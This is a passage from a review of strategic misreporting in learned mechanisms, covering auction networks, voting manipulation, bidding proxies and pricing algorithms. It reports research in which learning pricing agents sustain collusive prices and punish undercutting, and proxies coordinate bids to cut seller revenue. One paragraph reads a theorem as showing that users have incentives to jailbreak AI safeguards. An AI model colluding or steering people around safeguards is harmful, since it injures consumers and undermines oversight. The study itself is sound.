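On the original figures, RegretFormer looked clearly better than RegretNet, earning 12% more revenue with slightly weaker incentives to report honestly. The stronger search found about 70 times as much IC regret in RegretFormer as first reported, so much of the extra revenue may have come from breaking the constraint that the other two networks roughly kept. In a smaller auction with two bidders and two items, the measured IC regret of one version of RegretFormer rose from 0.00004 to 0.018, a factor of more than 450.

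The size of the search steps also matters, so more computation doesn't fully solve the problem. When You and colleagues tested RegretFormer with RegretNet's settings, the search found an IC regret of 0.011. With ALGnet's settings, which use fewer starts and fewer steps but make each step a hundredth of the size, it found 0.144. On RegretNet itself, the search with smaller steps did worse, finding only 0.0004 of the 0.0016. Testing every network with one standard setting will therefore understate the regret of some of them.

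Where more computation does help, the search takes many hours. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a search with 100 steps from each of 300 starts took 3 hours and gave an IC regret of 0.00015. A search with 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 starts took 217 hours and gave a regret of 0.00524, about 35 times as high.

You et al. used less computation by first searching for lies about one item at a time. With 1,000 possible bids per item, checking ten items separately takes 10,000 trials, while checking every combination would take 10³⁰. Each single-item lie is a misreport the bidder could make, so the largest gain among them is a lower bound on the true IC regret. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this bound was 0.0022. The original search had found a regret of only 0.0016, so it had missed larger gains available from lying about a single item.

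They then used the best single-item lies, separately and combined, as starting points for the uphill search. For ALGnet this reached 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, matching the result that had taken 217 hours. RegretFormer needed another 240 partly random starting points. In auctions small enough for an exhaustive search over a fine grid, the method came very close to the true answer. With two bidders and two items, it found 0.00071, and the true answer was 0.00072. The true answer is unknown for the larger auctions, so RegretFormer's 0.3658 could still be too low.

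### A 2026 auction for shared images

Searching for a profitable misreport is much easier when a bidder can lie about only one number. *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction in which several advertisers share one generated picture. Each advertiser has a public caption, such as "Pepsi can", and bids an amount per unit of alignment, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the picture matches the caption. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, blends the captions according to the bids and produces several candidates. The auction then picks the candidate with the highest total value, calculated from the bids.

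The payment rule comes from Myerson. If x(b) is the average alignment that a bid of b secures, the advertiser pays

b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

This payment rule charges for each extra bit of alignment at the lowest bid that would have secured it. If alignment never falls as the bid rises, bidders do best to bid their true value, because bidding more buys extra alignment for more than it is worth to them, and bidding less gives up alignment that would have cost less than it is worth. With an image generator, that condition isn't guaranteed to hold, because a higher bid may happen to produce a picture that matches the caption less well.

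Sun and colleagues therefore measured the gain from lying. They fixed one advertiser's bid at 0.3, varied the other's from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and averaged five runs at each bid. For every true value they tried, the best misreport raised the advertiser's gain by less than 4%. Computing these payments is slow, so they also tried a faster approximation of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. The possible gain from lying then rose, though it mostly stayed below 10%. In single runs with 50 candidate images, the possible gain averaged less than 15%.

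Because an advertiser can misreport only one number and the alignment curve is fairly smooth, testing 21 bids probably misses few profitable misreports. A more serious limitation is that the 4% figure comes from only two scenes, two advertisers and one rival bid. The test also holds the captions fixed, whereas a real advertiser might gain more by rewording its caption than by changing its bid. Sun and colleagues did not test this, although they expect the approximate Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments to offer some protection.

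### Voting rules that nobody can make strategy-proof

In a vote, a participant's type is its true preference among the candidates, and a misreport is an insincere ranking. Auction designers can aim for strategy-proofness, but designers of voting rules usually cannot. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that picks one winner without using chance can be strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. The theorem applies whenever at least three candidates can win and voters may submit any ranking.

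Under the Borda rule, a voter can gain by submitting an insincere ranking. With four candidates, the rule gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. If two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and a third voter's true ranking is B, A, C, D, honest ballots give A 8 points and B 7, so A wins. If the third voter instead submits B, C, D, A, A drops to 6 and B wins with 7. This misreport would fail under a rule that elects any candidate who beats every other head to head, because two of the three voters rank A first.

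The theorem guarantees that such an opportunity exists under every rule it covers, but not that opportunities are common or easy to spot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured the practical danger of manipulation by training over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically. The networks came in 26 sizes, and each voted under one of eight rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

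A network received one voter's utility for each candidate, together with one kind of limited information about the electorate:

- how many voters put each candidate first, or only the order of these totals;
- who beats whom head to head, with or without the margins, or with the margins merely ranked by size;
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely.

The network then chose among all possible rankings, of which there are 720 with six candidates. For training, Holliday and colleagues computed the best rankings with full knowledge of the other ballots and rewarded the network for picking one of them. They scored the finished networks by

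profit = (expected utility of the network's ballot − expected utility of an honest ballot) / (utility of the best candidate − utility of the worst),

averaged over thousands of new elections. The average can be negative, since a badly chosen lie may elect someone worse. As a benchmark they used an ideal manipulator, who sees every other ballot and always submits the best possible reply.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | How the networks fared |
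|---|---|---|
| Borda | Most points, by rank | Highly profitable, even for small networks |
| Plurality | Most first places | Highly profitable |
| Black's | The candidate who beats all others head to head; if none, Borda | Profitable, apparently because of the Borda step |
| Nanson | Repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores | Profitable in two of three models of the electorate |
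| Stable Voting | Settles ties left by Split Cycle | Barely profitable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |
| Instant Runoff | Repeatedly removes the candidate with fewest first places | Little profit, although the ideal manipulator did well |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat head to head | Among the least profitable |
| Split Cycle | Drops the weakest defeat in each cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), then elects the undefeated | Among the least profitable |

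Large networks that knew only who beats whom could profit from misreporting under all eight voting rules in two of the three models of the electorate. In the third, which places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not profit under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. Information about first-place votes was much less useful. With six candidates, it helped under Plurality but hardly at all under the other rules.

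Instant Runoff is the clearest example of a rule that can be manipulated in principle but is hard for a limited learner to exploit. The ideal manipulator gained more against it than against some of the other rules, but networks with limited information captured only a small part of that gain. Given only the names of the sincere winners, they achieved at most 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit. There was less to gain against Minimax and Split Cycle, but networks given head-to-head results came closer to the ideal against those rules than against Instant Runoff.

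This difference matters when choosing a rule, because a rule that offers little to gain from manipulation should remain fairly safe as manipulators improve, while one that is merely hard to exploit may not. Adding candidates raised the ideal manipulator's profit but lowered the share of it that the networks captured.

The experiment does not fully separate two causes of the gap between a network and the ideal manipulator. The network may have failed to learn the best use of its information, or the information may not have been enough for anyone to do better. A larger network would help only with the first. Comparing each network with the best possible strategy based on the same information would distinguish the two causes. Holliday and colleagues note that estimating that strategy by simulation is feasible for simple information, such as the order of first-place totals, but may be infeasible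 for a full table of margins.

Theoretical hardness was a poor guide to the networks' performance. Deciding whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected under Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, so no known method is fast in every case. But the networks needed only to do well on average, and they learned to manipulate the rule profitably in elections with up to six candidates. The experiment had one manipulator facing honest voters, and the ranking of the rules could change with groups of manipulators or when everyone votes strategically.

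### Turning a failed search into a proof

In both auctions and votes, a profitable misreport proves that the rule is not strategy-proof. However it was found, anyone can confirm it by running the rule once with the honest report and once with the false one, or repeatedly with each if the rule involves chance. A failed search is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one method, with one set of starting points and one budget, found no profitable misreport.

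Computational theory supports the same conclusion. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* considers mechanisms in which proxies report on users' behalf, and proves that deciding whether honesty is always optimal is coNP-hard. A profitable lie is a short, checkable proof that honesty is not always optimal, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Certification tries to close this gap by proving that no better misreport exists. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) does this for modified versions of RegretNet, built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a set of linear equations, and finding the best misreport is routine. A solver searches the on–off patterns, discarding whole groups when it can prove that they contain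 no better misreport. When it finishes, it has found the maximum gain from misreporting, exact apart from tiny rounding errors.

To compare ordinary searches with the true IC regret, Curry and colleagues had to replace parts of RegretNet that the solver could not represent exactly. On average, an uphill search of 1,000 steps found only about 60–80% of the true regret. In one network for two bidders and two items, the search found an average regret of 0.006, while the solver found 0.011.

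Each of these certificates covers one bidder at one set of values. The certificates remove the search error, but sampling error remains because Curry and colleagues computed them for 1,000 random sets. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of items. In networks of one design with two bidders, a certificate took about 5 seconds for two items and 161 seconds for three.

With a single item, a method can cover every bid at once. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) relies on another result of Myerson's. An auction that picks its winner without chance is strategy-proof if the winner would still win with any higher bid and pays the lowest bid that would have won. If a bid of 0.5 won but a bid of 0.6 lost against the same rivals, a bidder with a value of 0.6 would do better to bid 0.5.

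The solver searches all possible bids for any such reversal. If it proves there are none, the auction is fully strategy-proof. If it finds one, training can continue with a penalty for that case. If that fails, the auction can still correct the fault at the time of sale by raising the winner's price to the level above which that bidder would always win. A bidder who won't pay that much gets nothing.

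The method needs small networks. Guo and colleagues' own networks had two layers of 20 units. They also built a somewhat larger version of RegretNet that passed the check in full, although verifying each five-bidder auction took 21 to 100 minutes. With five bidders, this version earned slightly less than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve. Guo and colleagues conclude that violations had inflated the original RegretNet's revenue, and that comparing this revenue with that of strategy-proof auctions is misleading.

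Another way to avoid the search is to build honesty into the mechanism. *BundleFlow* (2025), on selling bundles of items, and *MenuNet* (2026), on matching problems such as assigning people to places, both do this with menus. The mechanism draws up a list of options that does not depend on the participant's own report, then gives them the option their report ranks highest, so lying can't get them a better one. BundleFlow does this for one bidder, and extending it to several with a reasonable amount of computation remains an open problem.

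Building honesty into a network can also rule out auctions that earn more. Guo and colleagues describe a case in which bidder 1 is equally likely to value an item at 1 or at 0.5. Bidder 2 bids zero when that value is 1 and slightly more than zero when it is 0.5. A strategy-proof auction can use bidder 2's bid to charge bidder 1 the full value, earning 0.75 on average. Some network designs guarantee honesty by never lowering a bidder's price when a rival bids more, so they can earn only about 0.5 here.

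Even a complete certificate covers only one fixed network, one round and one bidder acting alone. If a platform retrains its auction on past bids, every version could pass the check, yet a bidder could lower their own price tomorrow by bidding low today, as in the earlier two-round auction. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the retraining as well.

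## Bidding agents and the users who misinform them

An advertiser who uses a software bidding agent tells the agent, rather than the auction, what a click or a sale is worth. The agent then bids in thousands of auctions, often against rivals' agents. In a strategy-proof auction, an agent can do no better in any one round than to bid the value it was given. But whether the advertiser should give it the true value depends on how the agents learn.

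Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat this as a game between the users. User i has a true type sᵢ and declares a type pᵢ to a proxy, once, at the start. The proxies then play T rounds, and each tries to maximise what its user would earn if the declaration were true. The users care about their true payoffs, so user i ends up with

Uᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(sᵢ, aₜ),

where aₜ lists all the proxies' actions in round t. The declarations affect this only by changing what the proxies do. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game manipulation-free if each user does best by being honest when all the others are honest.

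### Why mislead a proxy that is on your side?

The proxies in this model are no-regret learners, so each one does about as well as the best fixed action would have done against the other proxies' actions. A user who lies to their proxy makes it optimise for the wrong goal, but the lie could still benefit the user because it can change how the proxy acts, which affects what the other proxies learn.

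Kolumbus and Nisan show the effect with two firms that choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is ½ per unit. In this game the average play of no-regret proxies settles at the equilibrium for the declared costs:

| Declared costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
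| 3/8 and ½ | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its proxy overproduce. That alone would hurt the firm, but the rival's proxy learns to cut back, which more than makes up for the loss. The last row shows the equilibrium between the users, in which both understate their costs and earn less than if both had been honest.

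The lying firm has in effect become a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a strategy before the other responds. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honesty is not optimal even for a user with a dominant action (one that is best whatever the others do), if that user would do better as a Stackelberg leader and can distort the declaration enough.

### Second-price and first-price auctions change places

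*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) applies the same idea to auctions. Its main example uses multiplicative weights, an algorithm that keeps a weight for every possible bid, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and bids at random in proportion to the weights. Suppose two agents using this algorithm bid against each other in repeated second-price auctions, one for a user who declares a value of 1 and the other for a user who declares 0.5.

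1. Both start by bidding more or less at random, up to their declared values.
2. The first proxy finds that bids below 0.5 sometimes lose, and moves to bids above 0.5. These all win at the same price, so nothing favours one over another, and its bids stay spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.
3. The second proxy now always loses. Every bid open to it earns zero, so its weights stop changing while its bids are still scattered between 0 and 0.5. A few early wins have tilted them slightly towards the top of that range.

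The first proxy therefore wins at an average price of about 0.27, whereas it would have paid 0.5 if both had bid honestly. The second proxy has almost no learning regret, because it would also have lost with higher bids.

Now suppose the first user's true value is only 0.4. With honest instructions, the rival's proxy has the higher value, learns to bid above 0.4, and wins every time. If the user instead declares a value of 1, the rival's proxy is the one that stops learning, and the user wins at about 0.27, gaining about 0.13 per auction. A larger lie increases the gain, because the rival's proxy then wins less often in the early rounds and has less evidence in favour of high bids. Lying backfires only if the rival's declared value is also high. The price tends towards half of the lower declaration, so winning stops being profitable once the rival declares about twice the user's true value.

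In a first-price auction, bids above 0.5 are no longer equally good, since the winner pays its own bid. The first proxy lowers its bids towards 0.5. If it goes below that, the second proxy starts to win and learns to bid higher. Eventually, the proxy with the higher declared value wins and pays roughly the lower declared value. The users therefore face what is in effect a second-price auction, so declaring their true values is optimal. The user with a value of 0.4 who declares 1 now wins, pays 0.5 and loses 0.1 each time.

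Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two mean-based proxies. A mean-based algorithm chooses an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total past payoff trails another's by more than γT, where γ goes to zero as T grows. Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, have this property. The proof also assumes that values stay constant, bids lie on a grid, proxies never bid above the declared value, and the overall pattern of bids converges.

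Other no-regret learners can behave differently in the same first-price auction. Suppose both users value the item at 1, and their proxies cycle together through bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, each winning half the time. Each earns about 0.271 per round, and no fixed bid would have earned more, so neither has any regret. The seller receives an average of 0.46 per round instead of about 1. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that each proxy could follow such a schedule as long as the other does, and switch to an ordinary learning algorithm if the other deviates.

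The second-price result also depends on how the proxies start learning. If both first bid at random for long enough, the eventual loser sees plenty of evidence that high bids are profitable, and both learn to bid their declared values. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect a smaller loss of revenue in real markets, where there are more bidders and their values vary. But Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, show that the runner-up may fail to learn honest bidding in strategy-proof auctions generally, as long as the rules don't involve chance.

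The favorable result for first-price auctions does not extend to auctions with several ad slots. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two users who value a click at 1 and compete for two slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other. Each winner pays its own bid per click. When both users were honest, the auctioneer collected 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium between the users, one declares an enormous value and the other about 0.54, and the auctioneer's share drops to 11%. Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if both exaggerate.

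### A user's gain when the rivals stand still

A user can also have reason to lie to a proxy that learns nothing. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (July 2026), Taksch Dube models a proxy as a fixed function π, which turns a report t into an action π(t), and holds the other proxies' behaviour constant. Let Reach be the set of actions that at least one report would produce, and let U(m) be the user's expected payoff from action m, given the true type θ. The proxy's within-range regret is

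W(θ) = max over m in Reach of U(m) − U(π(θ)),

the gap between the best action the proxy can be steered to and the action it takes after an honest report. The most that the user can gain by misreporting is

G(θ) = max over t of U(π(t)) − U(π(θ)).

Reach is exactly the set of actions π(t) over all possible reports t, so maximizing over reports gives the same value as maximizing over Reach. Both formulas also subtract the same honest payoff, so they are equal. Within-range regret is therefore the IC regret of the auction and the proxy taken together.

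The proof is almost trivial, but testers can use the result to decide where to look. A user has no reason to lie to a bad proxy unless some other report would make it act better. A proxy that bids zero whatever the user reports is useless, but it has no within-range regret. In 60,000 randomly generated games, Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than the proxy's full shortfall (measured against every possible action) in 58% of cases, and was zero in 20%.

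A sensible-looking cap on bids can create an incentive to lie. Suppose a user values an item at 100 in a first-price auction, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best bid is 50, which earns 25 on average. As a precaution, the proxy never bids more than 40% of the reported value, so after an honest report it bids 40 and earns 24 on average. The within-range regret is 1. The user can recover it by inflating the report by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, to 125, which raises the cap to 50 and gets the bid the user wanted.

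Dube presents the reversal found by Kolumbus and Nisan as a case of this identity, but holding the rivals fixed leaves out the effect that produces their second-price result. Suppose a user with a value of 0.4 honestly instructs a proxy, which faces a rival with a value of 0.5. Once the rival's proxy has learned to bid above 0.4, no bid against it is profitable, so the measured within-range regret is zero. Yet the user could have gained 0.13 per auction by declaring a value of 1 from the start. To detect that gain, a tester must rerun the whole learning process for each declaration, because replaying different bids against a log of the rival's old bids would miss it.

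### What a constraint on a proxy must give up

The cap is one example of a more general conflict. Suppose that among the actions a proxy can reach there is a single best one for the user, a\*, and that someone adds a constraint that can remove reachable actions but not create new ones. Dube defines three properties:

- **Binding:** after an honest report, the constrained proxy does something other than a\*.
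- **Truthful:** honest reporting is optimal for the user under the constraint.
- **Capability-preserving:** some report still leads to a\*.

No constraint can be binding while also keeping a\* reachable and honesty optimal. If a\* is still reachable, it is still the unique best action, so honesty is optimal only if the honest report leads to a\*, and then the constraint isn't binding.

When the value is 100, the 40% cap is binding and capability-preserving, so it cannot be truthful. A flat cap of 40 is binding and truthful, because no report can get a higher bid. But under the flat cap, the user can no longer recover the loss of 1 that a better report could recover under the 40% cap. In general, the user's loss from a constraint is the part a better report could recover plus the part no report can. A designer can shift loss between the two parts, but if the constraint moves the honest action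 away from a\*, the total loss remains.

A user's incentive to report honestly also depends on when the constraint is applied. If the proxy chooses an action and a filter then alters it, the user may be able to get around the filter by misreporting. If the proxy picks the best action for the user from a permitted set, honest reporting is optimal, though the set may exclude a\*.

All of this concerns one user at a time, and a constraint that is harmless to each user considered separately can still hurt a group. Dube gives the example of two proxies that can each hunt stag or hare. A proxy that hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and nothing otherwise. A proxy that hunts hare always gets 3. Against a partner equally likely to do either, hare is the better choice, so removing the stag option leaves both proxies with their best reply. But it also prevents them from both hunting stag, which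 lowers their total payoff from 8 to 6.

### Twenty-five language models under a cap

Dube tested the theory on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. Its instructions were to maximise the client's expected surplus. A program then cut the part of each bid above 40 to 40% of its size, a step not disclosed to the model. Dube tried 25 reported values from 50 to 650 to find the most profitable misreport.

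When a client with a true value of 200 reported it honestly, a typical model bid 100. The cap cut this bid to 64, for an expected gain of 29.0. When the client reported 375 instead, the model bid 188, the cap cut the bid to about 99, and the expected gain rose to 33.3. Averaged over five true values, the within-range regret was positive for every model. For 17 of the models it was 5.79, and the reports were inflated by an average factor of 1.76.

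Those 17 results are identical because the models all bid half of the reported value, up to 300. The experiment shows that most of the models bid well for a client in this auction. Some of the weaker models had lower within-range regret because they bid imprecisely, not because the cap gave their clients less reason to lie. A run with second-price payments isolates the effect of the cap, since honesty would be optimal there without the cap. Across five models, one from each provider, the most profitable reports in that run were still inflated by a factor of 1.54 on average.

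Dube also tried to restore honesty on the same five models in the first-price auction, either by offering a menu of four permitted bids or by disclosing the formula for the cap. These are the resulting within-range regrets:

| Model | Hidden cap | Menu of bids | Disclosed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 0 | 8.98 |
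| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.39 | 9.50 |

Disclosure helped only the two models that could work out which bid to submit to make the capped bid correct. The others overcorrected, and their clients would have had more to gain from lying than before. The menu did better, but it always included half of the reported value, which is the best bid for an honest client, so honest clients lost nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence about constraints that leave honest clients worse off.

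The trilemma is a theorem about any fixed function from reports to actions. Dube also reads it as a claim about AI alignment. If a model's safety layer changes the output but the user can still get their best output through another prompt, then describing their intentions honestly is not optimal, and they have an incentive to rephrase the request or jailbreak the model (trick it past its safeguards). Dube labels this an interpretation, and the experiment does not test it, because the cap came from the experimenter rather than from any model's safety training.

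The interpretation fits a filter applied to finished answers better than it fits training that changes which answers a model prefers. It also depends on whose interests count, because "best" here means best for the user. When a user asks for help with a crime, the safeguard is meant to make that outcome unreachable. The theorem shows only that a more profitable report exists, which may be of little use if that report is very hard to find.

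### A seller who exploits a learning buyer

In the cases so far, users gained at the expense of rivals or the seller, but a seller who knows how a buyer's proxy learns can gain at the buyer's expense. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item is drawn anew each round. They prove that if the buyer uses a mean-based learner, the seller can collect nearly all of the buyer's value for the items.

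Their example has a buyer whose value is ¼ half of the time, ½ a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller ¼ per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds to anyone who bids 1, and charges 1 for it after that. The buyer's proxy learns separately for each value:

| Value | What the proxy does at a price of 1 | Seller's revenue | Buyer's net gain |
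|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys to the end | 150 | 150 |
| ½ | Buys to the end | 150 | 0 |
| ¼ | Buys for 200 rounds, then stops | 100 | 0 |

The seller earns 400. The proxy keeps overpaying because it chooses bids by their total past payoff, and the free rounds gave a bid of 1 a large lead. With a value of ½, that lead runs out only in the last round. The proxy still has no learning regret because its total payoff is zero, the same as if it had never bought. By adding more bid levels with carefully timed free and expensive periods, the seller can bring the revenue close to 600, the buyer's full value for all the items. The same scheme works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution.

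The scheme depends on getting the buyer to bid above its value. If the proxy never does, a seller can still earn more than with a fixed price by running a first-price auction with a reserve that falls over time. In the example, a reserve of ½ for the first 400 rounds and ¼ afterwards earns 350. A buyer with a value of 1 keeps bidding ½ through the last round, although ¼ would win from round 401, because ½ has the larger cumulative payoff. Braverman and colleagues prove that for some distributions such an auction earns many times more than the best fixed price, but only a small fraction of the buyer's full value.

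### Learners that a seller cannot exploit

In the example with free rounds, the proxy would have done better to treat a value of ½ as if it were ¼. It would then have stopped buying after round 800 and kept a gain of 50. Braverman and colleagues therefore design a learner that, for each value, also has no regret about not playing as it does when its value is lower. Against this learner, no selling strategy earns noticeably more than the best fixed price. The proof uses incentive compatibility on the buyer's side, since the learner is in effect a bidder who would not gain by underreporting its value. The seller's average prices must then satisfy the same conditions as prices in a truthful auction, which caps the revenue.

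Later work generalised this to other games. Swap regret is how much more a learner would have earned by replacing each action, every time it was used, with the best fixed alternative for that action. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent facing a learner with vanishing swap regret can get no more per round, in the long run, than a Stackelberg leader would. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that any learner without this property can be exploited in some game. Learners with vanishing swap regret are not hard to build, because a standard construction turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

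Low swap regret for each value separately is not enough when the learner's value changes from round to round. The exploited buyer above chose between only two bids, and with two actions, no learning regret implies no swap regret. The buyer lacked a comparison across values. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) finds the same distinction between fixed and changing values, with mean-based learners safe from this kind of exploitation in first-price auctions when their values are fixed and known.

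Protection used to require accepting much higher regret. When adapted to values on a continuous scale, the learner designed by Braverman and colleagues has learning regret of order T^(7/8), compared with √T for ordinary algorithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 0.18 per round instead of 0.001. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) removes most of this extra regret with online gradient ascent, a simple method that adjusts the buyer's whole plan for turning values into bids by a small step after each round. The method has regret of order √T and limits the seller to roughly the revenue of the best fixed reserve price.

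Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, explain why this works and show that many other algorithms would do. They describe the buyer's plan by the probability of each bid, and measure regret as if the payoff continued in a straight line from its slope at the current plan. This linearised regret is never smaller than ordinary learning regret, and it limits the seller directly:

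seller's revenue ≤ T × (revenue per round from the best fixed price) + linearised regret against always bidding zero.

Any algorithm that keeps linearised regret low is therefore safe. Low ordinary regret is not enough. Cai and colleagues construct a buyer with negative learning regret from whom the seller still extracts extra revenue per round on average. One of their algorithms limits the seller's total extra revenue to a constant, regardless of the number of rounds. These guarantees cover first-price auctions in which the seller can vary only the reserve, while the older and slower learner is safe against a much wider range of selling schemes.

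### Budgets and return targets

Most advertisers also give their proxies a budget or a target return, and some of these proxies may then be unable to achieve low learning regret. A single proxy can achieve it if the rival bids come from a fixed distribution. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, October 2026) studies repeated second-price auctions in which each proxy bids its value times a multiplier α, which it adjusts over time to stay within its constraint. It shows that no method that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee low regret for every proxy at once. In some markets, at least one bidder's learning regret or overspending must grow almost in proportion to the number of auctions, even if the platform coordinates all the multipliers.

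The argument starts by linking regret to instability. For a bidder with a budget, let μₜ = 1/αₜ − 1, so that a higher μ means a lower bid. If the bidder's payoff changes smoothly with its spending, then

learning regret ≥ (σ/2) Σₜ (μₜ − μ̄)² + μ\* × (unspent budget) − v̄,

where μ̄ is the average of μₜ, μ\* is its best fixed value in hindsight, v̄ is the largest possible value of an item, and σ is larger the more smoothly the payoff responds. A proxy whose multiplier keeps swinging must therefore have high regret. If every bidder had low regret and kept within its budget, the multipliers would have to be nearly steady, and one could read off from them an approximate pacing equilibrium, a set of fixed multipliers that suits every bidder given the others. But finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and nobody knows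 an efficient method for that.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that difficult markets exist but not that they are common. It also assumes that the number of auctions is at most polynomial in the number of bidders. With exponentially many auctions, the proxies could find an equilibrium by brute force and then keep playing it.

However, Yang and colleagues also found high regret in a market with only three bidders and three kinds of item. Bidder 1 has the highest value for the first item, and bidder 3 sets the price bidder 1 pays for it. Bidder 1 sets the price bidder 2 pays for the second, and bidder 2 sets the price bidder 3 pays for the third. If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more and bids less. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, which raises bidder 1's costs and makes it lower its bids. In simulations with two widely used kinds of bidding algorithm, the bid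 multipliers cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to time.

A platform that supplies such proxies cannot, in general, promise each advertiser a result close to the best available in hindsight. This also limits what one can predict about these markets from the user-agent game, because Kolumbus and Nisan's analysis assumes that the proxies' regret vanishes as they learn. Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor how much the multipliers fluctuate, as a warning sign of high regret. A steady multiplier does not rule out high regret, however. A proxy with an ample budget that always bids half its value in a second-price auction never changes its multiplier but still misses profitable items.

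## Pricing agents that learn not to undercut

Price competition, like an auction, has rules that rely on participants' incentives. Each seller sets its own price and wants to win customers by charging less than the others. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has long banned secret price-fixing deals and relied on competition to keep prices low. Sellers increasingly let learning algorithms set their prices, and these algorithms can keep prices high without any deal. A tester wants to know whether an algorithm passes up a price cut because its rivals would retaliate or because it has not learned that the cut would raise its profit.

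### The threat that makes undercutting unprofitable

Most of the experiments below use the same simple market. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply, and with 100 potential customers, seller i sells

qᵢ = 100 · exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / ( 1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) ).

The sum covers all the sellers, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. A cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them. With two sellers, the profits per round are:

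| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Best undercut | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.17 | 20.08 |

The competitive price is the equilibrium of a single round because neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The two sellers earn the most together at the monopoly price, but either could raise its own profit by 22% by undercutting the other, so they cannot sustain that price in a single round.

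Repetition changes this if the sellers can punish a price cut. Suppose both charge 1.92 until someone undercuts, and 1.47 forever afterwards. Let δ be the value a seller puts on a profit in the next round relative to the same profit now. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that neither seller gains by undercutting if, for both,

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N),

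where C is the profit at the high price, D the profit from undercutting for one round, and N the competitive profit. Here the threshold is 7.42/18.88, or about 0.39. With four sellers it rises to about 0.56, because an undercutter takes customers from three rivals at once.

The threat also depends on the rival noticing. If it detects a cut with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' condition becomes

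δ ≥ (D − C) / ( D − C + ρ(C − N) ).

At a detection rate of one in ten, the threshold for two sellers goes up from 0.39 to 0.87.

High prices of this kind pass a best-response test. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, staying at 1.92 is worth 675 in total, while undercutting once and then facing the competitive price is worth about 465. The test has to let the rival's prices respond, because replaying a log of old prices would misleadingly show a gain of 7.42 from undercutting in every round. The same problem arises with bidding agents.

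### Q-learners that punish price cuts

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can arrive at such strategies by themselves. They put two Q-learners in the market described above. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, p), each predicting the total future profit from charging price p in situation s. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round the program updates one entry:

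Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [ profit + δ · max over p′ of Q(s′, p′) ],

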